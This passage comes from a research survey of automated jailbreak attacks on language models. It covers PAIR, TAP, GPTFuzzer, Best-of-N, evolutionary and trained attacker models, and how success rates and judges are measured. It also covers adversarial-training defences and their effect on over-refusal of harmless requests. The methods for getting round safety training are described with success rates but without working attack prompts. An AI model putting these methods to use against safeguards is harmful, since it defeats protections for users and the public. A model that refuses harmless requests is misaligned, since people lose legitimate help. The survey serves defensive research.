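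Their other theorem gives an upper bound on the "safety net", the difference in unsafe reward between a model trained for that reward from the start and a safe model retrained for it. The bound alone does not guarantee that the safe model resists retraining, and it can be loose. Suppose the unsafe reward is the safe reward with its sign reversed. Safety training multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(safe reward/β), and retraining multiplies them by exp(−safe reward/β). The factors cancel, so retraining restores the reference model, with a reward gap of zero at every prompt. If refusing earns a safe reward of 1, complying earns 0, and the reference model complies 90% of the time, then the retrained model also complies 90% of the time. No model can comply more than 100% of the time, so the safety net is at most 0.1, far below the bound of 2.

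The theorem is also about an attacker who changes the model's weights, which LIAR never does. To quantify the safety net, Beetham and colleagues drew ten suffixes for each request, found the perplexity of an agreeing first word after each one, and subtracted the lowest from the highest. The difference was largest for Llama 2, the most resistant model, and smallest for Falcon, one of the easiest to attack. It may be a useful sign of how strongly a model avoids that word. But it compares suffixes, while the theorem compares responses, so the match with success rates doesn't confirm the theorem.

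### Selection and mutation

LIAR and Best-of-N don't use what an attacker could learn from earlier attempts. An evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts, scores each one, and builds the next generation from the best by combining parts of two prompts or rewording one. Selection concentrates the search on what has worked, and mutations such as rewording supply new variants. If selection is too strict, the population fills up with near-copies that fail together, so these searches usually select partly at random.

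AutoDAN evolves readable prompts in this way and can start from handwritten jailbreaks. It is a different attack from the gradient-based AutoDAN in the comparisons with ReMiss. Its loop would work with any score, but the published attack needs more than the text a model returns. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) classes it with attacks that require full access to the model, and *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for it only on open models.

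GPTFuzzer works from text alone. It begins with a pool of handwritten jailbreak templates, each of which can hold any request. A tree search picks a template, favoring those that have worked well or rarely been tried, and a language model rewords it. Because each template can be tested on many requests, the search can rank templates even though each verdict is only yes or no. A template that works on 7 of 50 requests is probably better than one that works on 2. The drawback, as Mehrotra and colleagues point out, is that GPTFuzzer needs successful jailbreaks to start from.

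A search can also get a graded score by asking the judge for one. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary search with a judge that rates harm from 0 to 5, so partly harmful responses could guide it. They counted ratings of 4 or 5 as successes and reached a 90% success rate on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, over 50 HarmBench requests. They then sent the 40 prompts with the most harmful results, unchanged, to other models. These prompts succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 70% on GPT-5 and 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7. The 40 prompts had already worked on one model, so rates for all 50 requests would probably be lower.

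### Attacker models that revise their prompts

In PAIR, an attack by Chao and colleagues, a language model mutates the prompts. This attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's response and the judge's verdict, and uses the full conversation so far to write the next prompt. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, for a budget of 90 calls to the target. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna-13B, with an average of ten calls per success, and on 48% against a GPT-4 model. It succeeded on 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. GCG succeeded on 56% against Vicuna and 2% against Llama 2, with the same judge and about 256,000 evaluations per request.

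Beetham and colleagues found that most of PAIR's success comes from repeated sampling rather than from the conversation between its two models. Against GPT-3.5, the usual 30 conversations of three rounds succeeded on 98.8% of requests, while 90 first drafts with no revision succeeded on 92.7%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 82 requests, which would mean revision added five successes. GPT-3.5 was such an easy target that there was little room for improvement, and revision may help more against a harder one.

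Mehrotra and colleagues' attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), extends PAIR by following several lines of revision at once. In each round,

1. the attacker model writes several variations of every prompt still in the running;
2. an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work, before the target sees them;
3. the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the responses;
4. if none has succeeded, only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

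Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 calls to the target, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 37.7. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success fell from 84% to 48% when it was allowed only one variation per round instead of several. Without the two pruning steps, success stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the attack made nearly twice as many calls. Pruning therefore mainly saves calls to the target, but it requires more work from the evaluator.

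Guo and colleagues train the attacker model instead of only prompting it. Their objective has the same form as LIAR's, with a reward based on the judge's verdict. An untrained attacker almost never gets that reward, so they first train it on deliberately weakened copies of the target, starting with the weakest. They also reward variety, because reinforcement learning otherwise tends to repeat one successful attack. The trained model succeeded on 65.5% of HarmBench requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with 39% for TAP, and on 62% against GPT-4o, compared with 37.5% for TAP. Making weakened copies requires access to a model's weights, so someone attacking a closed model would have to train the attacker on weakened copies of an open one.

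### Experience from earlier requests

PAIR and TAP carry nothing over from one request to the next. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that reuses experience from earlier requests. With up to 80 attempts per request, it succeeded on 93% to 97% of AdvBench requests against Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.1 and Qwen3.5, 10 to 12 percentage points above the next-best attack on each model. TAP succeeded on fewer than 60% against Kimi and MiniMax. Over a run of 400 requests to Qwen3.5, the new attack's average number of attempts per request fell from 19.7 to 10.9.

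Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, had an AI agent revise 47 published attacks, which raised the attacks' average success rate on four models from 18.8% to 47.3%. The team then gave coding agents the resulting collection, 50 new requests and a limit of ten target calls per request. The agents succeeded on 100% of the requests with GPT-5.6-Sol, 92% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The limit excludes calls made while developing the attacks on other models. Still, a model's resistance to an old attack is apparently weak evidence that it would resist a revised version.

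### Whether the prompts close the reward gap

None of these methods measures the reward gap, and an attack can succeed without changing it. For example, suppose every response counts as either harmful or a refusal, and that after some prompt the target gives a harmful response 1% of the time and the reference model does so 70% of the time. Their log-odds of refusing are +4.6 and −0.8, so the gap is 5.4. Sending this prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response, and the gap stays at 5.4.

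The prompts that Best-of-N finds are better than that, but most still fail more often than they work. Hughes and colleagues resent successful text prompts to the same models 100 times each and got harmful responses about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One would expect this from a search that stops at its first success, which may be a lucky one. A harmful response rate of 30% puts the target's log-odds of refusing at +0.8. If the reference model still complied 70% of the time, the gap would be 1.7, much smaller than before but not zero.

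A prompt that works 90% of the time has log-odds of −2.2, and with the same reference model its gap would be −1.4. Methods that revise their prompts or test each one several times are more likely to find such prompts. But misspelling or rewording a request can also change how the reference model responds to it, so the target's responses alone aren't enough to determine the size of the gap.

Researchers could settle it for open models. LIAR and PAIR both attacked Vicuna models, whose reference models are public. For each successful prompt, researchers could sample responses from the Vicuna model and its reference model, have a judge sort them and compare the odds. A few hundred responses from each model would be enough for a prompt that works 30% of the time, but a prompt that works once in a thousand attempts would need tens of thousands.

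## How success is measured

An attack success rate depends on the requests, the judge, the number of attempts and the target's settings, as well as on the attack and the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a published rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack under stated conditions gets a response that meets some definition of success, for a request drawn from some population of harmful requests. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and both estimates are reasonably accurate. For example, if more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better, however large the trial. Chouldechova and colleagues found similarly invalid comparisons in well-cited work on jailbreaks.

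### The requests

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, contains 520 requests written by a language model. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. An attack that succeeds on one of these succeeds on nearly all of them, so the set holds less information than its size suggests. HarmBench has 400 test requests, labelled by subject and type, and includes a classifier for judging responses. JailbreakBench has 100 requests. With 100 requests, a measured success rate of 50% could reflect a true rate from about 40% to 60% because of sampling error alone. With 400, the range is about 45% to 55%.

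Some test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaks. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Without any attack, Llama 2 7B had a "success rate" of 31% on this set and Vicuna 7B had 52%. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks worked especially well on requests about political activities, even though OpenAI prohibited them. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category. A high success rate on such requests may just mean that the model answers reasonable questions.

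Other requests have no good answer. Souly and colleagues cite one that asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. They built the StrongREJECT benchmark to avoid both problems. It has 313 requests in six categories, all of which the major developers' models refused at the time. Each is specific enough that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, which makes responses easy to check. However, the benchmark leaves out requests for rare expert knowledge, where a jailbreak could do the most damage.

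### Keyword matching, classifiers and rubrics

Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains nothing from a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". A safety classifier, such as Meta's LlamaGuard or the HarmBench classifier, is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. A rubric judge is a general-purpose language model given the request, the response and written scoring instructions.

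Suppose a target model answers "Explain how to do [harmful task]" like this:

"Of course! [Harmful task] takes patience and good planning. Gather everything you need, work through the steps in order, and check the result at the end."

A model may agree to help with a harmful request but give no usable information. Keyword matching counts this response as a success because it contains no refusal. A classifier might label it unsafe because it agrees to help, or safe because it contains no usable information, depending on the classifier's training examples. A rubric judge that looks for useful information would give it a very low score.

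StrongREJECT's rubric asks whether the model refused, and how specific and how convincing the response is on scales from 1 to 5. After rescaling the last two to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the invented response gets the lowest mark for being specific and 2 out of 5 for being convincing, its score is (0 + 0.25)/2, or 0.125. An average StrongREJECT score isn't a success rate. An average of 0.4 could come from perfect answers to 40% of the requests or from mediocre answers to all of them.

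Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with people on 1,361 responses, using 17 jailbreaks and four models. They took the median of five people's ratings as the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of this table shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 would be a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal:

| Judge | Average overestimate | Average size of error | Match with human ranking |
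|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| PAIR's rubric | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The criterion a judge used mattered more than the kind of judge. The HarmBench classifier did about as well as the StrongREJECT rubric, and both did far better than PAIR's rubric, which checks whether a response violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines. OpenAI's classifier had a fairly small average error only because most of the responses were harmless and it flagged few of any kind. Its average error was 0.76 on responses that people rated as at least partly harmful.

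Keyword matching tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. The published averages imply that people gave about three quarters of the responses the lowest possible rating, and that keyword matching counted nearly two thirds of those as successes. This seriously weakens the evidence on the reward gap, since ReMiss's main results and the reward gap's AUROC of 0.97 both relied on keyword matching.

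### How a judge's errors distort comparisons

Let α be the true success rate when an attack gets one response per request. Let TPR be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that one judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. Suppose α is 50% for both, and the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. Its accuracy is 80% on both models, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Andriushchenko and colleagues had a similar problem. Their judges often misclassified one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made the same mistake with other models.

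Solving for the true rate gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Researchers could use this to correct their results, but they would need to measure both error rates separately for each model and attack, and few do. The correction also fails if the judge flags harmful and harmless responses about equally often, because the denominator is then close to zero and the measured rate barely depends on the true one.

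In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models to 100 HarmBench requests, sent plainly or with one of four attacks. On a balanced sample of responses, half of them harmful, four widely used judges averaged less than 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful didn't help much, and neither did combining the judges. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

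The near-chance accuracy in Schwinn and colleagues' study applies to hard cases, not to everything a model writes. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. This helps explain why the HarmBench classifier did well in Souly and colleagues' test. The studies also defined harm differently. Souly and colleagues measured how useful a response would be to an attacker, while Schwinn and colleagues rated the model's willingness to comply and counted instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work.

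Hard cases matter most for attacks that keep trying until the judge flags a response, such as Best-of-N. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people also considered harmful. This correction may be too severe, since a search that stops at a false alarm might have found a real jailbreak if it had continued. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request.

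A rubric judge can also give different verdicts on the same response, because it is a language model that picks its words partly at random. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies this randomness together with that of the attacks, including Best-of-N, PAIR and TAP. It builds on work by Fraser and colleagues, who found that safety results can vary surprisingly between runs and recommended doing repeated runs.

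Most judges read only the final response, which isn't enough when the target is an agent that plans, stores information and uses tools. In tests by Mia and colleagues, a defence could remove the harmful final response while the agent's plans, memory or tool use remained unsafe.

### Whether the answers are any good

Few judges can tell whether harmful instructions would work. A published attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, they got mostly empty or incoherent answers.

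Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of quality on questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse ordinary questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them with eight kinds of attack and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy,

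counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so that refusals don't count as mistakes. On primary-school mathematics, the original Llama 3.1 70B was right 94% of the time. PAIR's jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by as much as 91%, to less than 10%. Filling the prompt with example conversations in which a model answers forbidden questions cost very little accuracy. An attack's success rate was no guide to its tax.

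They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training by rewording mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs. PAIR and TAP each got answers to more than 99% of these problems, which most measures would count as almost perfect success, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable Claude models lost less. They applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five scientific benchmarks. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 with the longest reasoning lost 7.7%.

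The attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 put the question into a cipher, and more capable models are better at decoding it. In a sample of transcripts, how well a model decoded the question strongly predicted how accurate its answers were. PAIR and TAP have another model rewrite the prompt. If that model drops a number from a mathematics problem, the target model can't recover it. In TAP and one version of PAIR, Nikolić and colleagues told the attacking model not to change the question, but it could still do so.

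GCG, which searches for a suffix to add to the prompt, barely reduced the accuracy of any of the Claude models, as one would expect when the question itself stays intact. The models would normally answer the questions in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, so this result measures only how the added text affects accuracy, not whether GCG can overcome a refusal.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across the Claude models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions where careful reasoning helps, and 12.0% on a biology test that depends mostly on recall. In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

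### One attempt or many

ASR@1 measures how often a single attempt works. It matters to a developer who wants to know how reliable an attack is, or to an attacker who may get only one chance. ASR@10 measures how many requests an attacker can succeed on with ten tries and the ability to recognise a good answer. Two attacks with the same ASR@1 can differ widely in ASR@10, because extra attempts help little when the successes are concentrated on a few requests.

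Raising the temperature at which the target samples its responses can spread the successes over more requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 plain requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 decoding settings, with 49 responses for each. ASR@1 stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. ASR@49 rose steadily with temperature because some requests that had never worked now had a small chance of working. Many others became less likely to work, but 49 attempts were usually still enough for at least one success.

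Unequal numbers of attempts explain a surprising result by Huang and colleagues, who reported that changing the decoding settings was a far better attack than GCG on Llama 2 13B, succeeding on 89% of requests compared with GCG's 31%. Their method drew 392 responses per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 draws 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG the same number of attempts by testing 392 of the 500 suffixes it produces during its search.

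They also sent Llama 2 7B the same 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, with no jailbreak. A judge counted at least one response as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about as many attempts and a different judge, and most had stayed below 60%. The 83% overstates how easily Llama 2 gives up harmful information, because many of the requests were harmless and the judge had 50 chances per request to make a mistake. But the jailbreaks had the same advantages. Any attack that reports its best result from many attempts should at least do better than repeating the plain request.

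### Comparing attacks at the same number of calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give every attack the same target-call budget. If B is the budget, then

ASR@B = (requests with a success in the first B calls) / (all requests).

Every response from the target counts as a call, including refusals and any responses that an attack uses to prepare. An ASR-budget curve plots the attack success rate (ASR) for each budget from 1 to 100 calls. Two attacks can have the same rate after 100 calls even if one of them reached it after five.

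Target calls are a sensible basis for comparison because every text-only attack needs them and anyone can count them. Providers also limit them, and may suspend an account that sends repeated harmful requests. Some researchers compare attacks by total computation instead, but outsiders can't calculate that for a closed model.

The team tested 11 attacks on two Llama 3.1 models, two open-weight gpt-oss models from OpenAI, and GPT-4o. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100 calls. If a paper reports only one budget, the attack that appears stronger depends on which budget it is.

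TAP's early lead is 34 of the 200 HarmBench requests, while Best-of-N's final lead is only nine. Best-of-N is also the attack most likely to benefit from false alarms by the judge, Llama Guard 4, so the evidence for Best-of-N overtaking TAP is weaker than the evidence for TAP's early lead. The average over all five models on JailbreakBench showed a similar reversal, with TAP ahead after ten calls, the two tied after 30, and Best-of-N ahead after 100.

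These are the average results on HarmBench across the five models:

| Attack | Calls allowed | Success rate | Average calls used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 100 | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 8 | 90.7% | – |
| CipherChat | 5 | 88.5% | – |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 100 | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 100 | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 100 | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 100 | 60.8% | 47.8 |
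| GPTFuzzer | 100 | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 27.7% | 80.4 |
| DeepInception | 8 | 24.1% | – |

CodeAttack, CipherChat and DeepInception are small sets of handwritten templates, so they run out of prompts after five or eight calls. Two of them did better than six of the seven attacks that write prompts with a language model, though counting calls leaves out the time people spent devising the templates.

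The averages don't show the large differences between models. After 100 calls, TAP succeeded on 85.0% of requests to GPT-4o and Best-of-N on 54.5%, but on gpt-oss-120b TAP succeeded on 22.5% and Best-of-N on 71.0%. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on none of the HarmBench requests to gpt-oss-120b, but on 47% of the JailbreakBench ones. It begins by building a stock of prompts, so one bad start may have spoiled the run.

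He and colleagues count calls to the attacker model separately from calls to the target. To reach 60% success on JailbreakBench requests to the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM needed one target call and an average of 17.5 attacker calls, while PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 attacker calls. Someone who runs the attacker model on their own computer and worries about having their account suspended would prefer ReNeLLM, but a developer with unlimited access to the target might prefer PAIR. Combining the two counts into a single total would require assuming how many attacker calls are worth one target call, and the answer differs between these two users.

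The attacker model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small, so a better one might improve the attacks that rely on it. Using Mistral-7B instead raised AutoDAN's average on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0%, but changed the averages of the other six attacks by at most about five points. For two of the models, He et al. also recalculated the curves on random resamples of the requests. The curves kept their general shapes, although the uncertainty ranges of some attacks overlapped. The resampling doesn't account for mistakes by the judge or random variation between runs.

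### Results on recent frontier models

He et al. ran a smaller test on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in February 2026. They allowed 20 calls to the target model for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests. GPT-4o rated the responses using a rubric, and only the highest rating counted as a success.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
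|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| Best result from any attack tested | 85% | 80% | 57% |

The last row gives results for an attack that the paper introduces and its variants. Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro only with Best-of-N would have given a success rate of 2%, when another attack could reach 80% with the same number of calls. Gemini would look the safest of the three models if tested only with TAP, and the least safe if tested only with ReNeLLM. Apart from the judge's mistakes, each figure is a minimum for the success rate an attacker could achieve, and a weak attack gives a very low minimum.

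The choice of judge still matters. Best-of-N's final responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.25. Even if the 12% that counted as successes under the stricter rubric all had perfect scores, they would contribute only 0.12 to that average. More than half of it must have come from responses that the rubric didn't count, so some of those were probably partial answers.

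Stronger attacks have also worked on newer models. Ma and colleagues' coding agents succeeded at least 80% of the time on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, with at most ten calls to the target model per request. The requests and attacks differed from those of He and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't show whether resistance is improving.

A low rate for transferred prompts is even weaker evidence of safety. Most of the prompts that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4.7 failed, but the researchers had found those prompts on another model and hadn't adapted them to Opus. Even if an attack failed on all 100 requests in a benchmark, its true success rate on similar requests could be about 3%, and a different attack could succeed on most of them.

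## Training and filtering against prompts found by search

Developers can train a model to refuse the prompts that a search finds, but attackers can then run the search again on the retrained model. Adversarial training therefore repeats the search as the model changes.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, where an inner search looks for the small change to a picture that causes the largest error, and an outer step trains the classifier on the changed picture. For a chat model trained with DPO, the equivalent is to choose the model π that minimises

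the average over requests x of [the maximum over x′ in A(x) of −log σ(β × gap(x′))].

A(x) is the set of modified prompts that the attacker may use for the request x, and −log σ(β × gap) is DPO's training loss. The loss falls as the reward gap grows. With β at 0.1, it is 1.31 for a gap of −10, 0.69 for a gap of zero and 0.31 for a gap of 10. The prompt with the highest loss is therefore the one where the implicit reward favours refusal least, so the inner step is the search that ReMiss would run with an unweighted reward gap. The outer step then trains the model to widen the gap at that prompt.

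Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, and a weak search makes the model look safer than it is. Deciding what A(x) should contain is also hard. For a picture, developers can limit how far each pixel may change, but text has no such natural limit. Training misses many attacks if A(x) is too narrow, and it teaches the model to refuse harmless requests if A(x) includes prompts that no longer ask for anything harmful.

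### Adversarial Preference Learning

Wang and colleagues put this objective into practice in Adversarial Preference Learning (APL), which starts with an attacker and a defender that are both copies of the reference model. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Sample 1,024 prompts from a public dataset in which people compared pairs of responses for harmlessness.
2. Have the attacker write eight variants of each prompt.
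3. Score each variant by the defender's log-odds of the worse response minus α times the reference model's.
4. Train the attacker with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring variant to the lowest-scoring one.
5. Train the defender with DPO to prefer the better response after the highest-scoring variant.

The main results use an α of 0.2. Thirty rounds took about eight hours and produced about 246,000 variants, but only eight per sampled prompt, so the search is light compared with GCG's.

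The two responses come from the dataset, where people wrote or chose them for the original prompt. The better one isn't always a refusal, and neither necessarily suits the attacker's variant.

The main experiment used Mistral-7B-Instruct. It used Llama Guard to measure how often the model gave unsafe responses to the dataset's test prompts, and HarmBench's classifier to evaluate the attacks. MT-Bench rates general usefulness out of ten.

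| Training | Unsafe responses | Plain harmful requests | GCG | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5.88% | 56.25% | 67.50% | 6.78 |
| DPO on the original prompts | 2.12% | 32.50% | 58.75% | 6.85 |
| APL with an untrained attacker | 1.30% | 31.25% | 55.00% | 6.53 |
| APL scored by a reward model | 0.69% | 22.50% | 48.75% | 6.88 |
| APL | 0.43% | 11.25% | 41.25% | 6.59 |

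About 136 of 2,312 responses were unsafe before training (5.88%) and 10 were unsafe after it (0.43%). The model became slightly less useful. Its MT-Bench score dropped by 0.19, and GPT-4 chose its answers over the original model's 46.5% of the time in direct comparisons that corrected for length.

Some of APL's lead over ordinary DPO may come from a different β. The DPO run used 0.1, while the best APL run used 0.01 for the defender, which lets the model move much further from its starting point. Wang and colleagues found that lower values consistently made the defender more harmless. The version with an untrained attacker is a fairer comparison because it also used 0.01, and APL still did clearly better than that version on plain requests and GCG.

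APL made much less difference on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already harder to attack. GCG's success rate fell from 16.25% to 13.75%, and unsafe responses fell from 1.95% to 1.34%, the same as with ordinary DPO.

### Whether the implicit reward was a better guide

The reward model in the fourth row of the table is a separate model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same human comparisons. They conclude that scoring prompts by the defender's own probabilities works better and avoids reward hacking, in which training exploits a reward model's mistakes. The attacker guided by the reward model kept presenting requests as fiction, while APL's attacker used more irony and loaded assumptions.

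The numerical evidence is limited. APL produced about 10 unsafe responses and the reward-model version about 16. The GCG rates are consistent with a test set of 80 requests; if so, the difference is six requests.

Wang and colleagues also tried several scores and had GPT-4o judge, on 60 prompts, whether the trained model's response was more harmless than the original model's. The trained model won on 50 prompts with α at 0.2, while the version using the reward model won on 46. The other five values of α led to 39 to 45 wins, with the fewest at α = 1, which is the exact reward gap. Only one of the six weights beat the reward model, and the team reported its main result on the same 60 prompts.

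A score borrowed from SimPO, which has no reference model, also won on 50 prompts. APL therefore gives no clear evidence that comparing the defender with a reference model helps find better training prompts. The target's own odds may be enough, as they may have been for ReMiss.

### Opponents with different goals

In the min-max objective, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that this makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker wins if a prompt makes the defender write gibberish, because the defender has failed to give a good response, even though the output isn't harmful.

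The AdvGame method gives the attacker a narrower goal. The attacker tries to get the defender to comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. The defender has to do the opposite, so it can't win by refusing everything. A judge also rejects any rewording that changes what the original request asked for, which deals with part of the difficulty of defining A(x).

The team then ran new attacks on the trained models. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%. GCG's fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, but it remained the most successful of the three. The attacker used in training writes ordinary language, and the team relies on perplexity filters to catch unreadable suffixes.

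An attacker's prompts can also become less varied during training, which gives the defender plenty of practice against one style of attack and little against others. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this loss of variety in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, where they trained both sides with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Two recent remedies didn't solve it.

### Protection against other attacks

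Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to another. They ran GCG and PAIR afresh on every defended model instead of reusing old prompts. One of the defences, CAT, searches for attacks in the model's embeddings during training. It uses gradients to shift the numbers that represent a prompt, which don't have to match real words, and trains the model to resist the result.

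This table shows success rates before and after CAT. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, out of 50 from the XSTest benchmark.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 19.5% | 11.0% → 31.0% | 72% → 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.5% → 1.0% | 18.5% → 15.5% | 98% → 18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.5% → 2.0% | 31.0% → 15.5% | 98% → 64% |
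| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0% → 6.5% | 32.0% → 23.0% | 100% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.0% → 1.0% | 27.0% → 3.5% | 94% → 58% |

GCG became much less successful on every model. PAIR's success fell by a smaller proportion on four of them, and on Llama 2 it almost tripled, from 22 of 200 requests to 62. Small shifts in the embeddings may resemble GCG's suffixes more than they resemble PAIR's rewritten requests. That would explain why the protection carried over poorly to PAIR, but not why PAIR became more successful on Llama 2. Such training can therefore backfire, though it did so on only one of the five models.

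The Llama 2 result also shows that a model can refuse more and still be easier to jailbreak. After CAT, it answered only 10 of the 50 harmless requests, but PAIR elicited nearly three times as many harmful responses from it.

Protection can also fail to carry over in the other direction, from PAIR to GCG. Another defence trains models on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. On Qwen2.5 14B, it cut PAIR's success rate from 27.0% to 10.0%, but GCG's only from 46.0% to 43.0%.

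Coalson and Hong's own method looks for a direction in the model's internal state whose removal stops the model from refusing. It then trains the model to refuse with that direction removed, looks for a new one and repeats the process up to ten times, removing all the earlier directions each time. The aim is a model with several independent ways to refuse, so that an attack has to suppress all of them. This is a kind of adversarial training in which the adversary interferes with the model's internal state instead of its prompt.

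After this training, GCG succeeded on at most 3.0% of requests to any of the five models in the table, and PAIR on at most 4.0%. Best-of-N's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 98% to 14%, even with 7,200 attempts per request. Another attack, FlipAttack, still succeeded on 21.5% of requests to Gemma 2 9B. When Coalson and Hong forced Llama 3 8B to begin with a few words of agreement, it went on to give a harmful response more than 83% of the time. Averaged over models and attacks, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time against this method and 2.1% against LAT, the best rival, a difference that could be due to chance.

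Li and Liu ran a narrower test, in which the new attacks came from the same search method as the training prompts. They trained Qwen models to resist four of their logit-gap suffixes and kept four others for testing. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the unseen suffixes worked on 63.8% of requests, and a fresh search found others that worked on 56.2%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the unseen suffixes worked on 1.5%, and the fresh search found none that worked. The larger model seems to have learned something more general than resistance to the four training suffixes, though the experiment used only one training setup.

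### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest checks for it with questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. The min-max objective does nothing to prevent over-refusal. It rewards a wider gap at harmful prompts and ignores all other prompts, so a model that refused everything would score very well.

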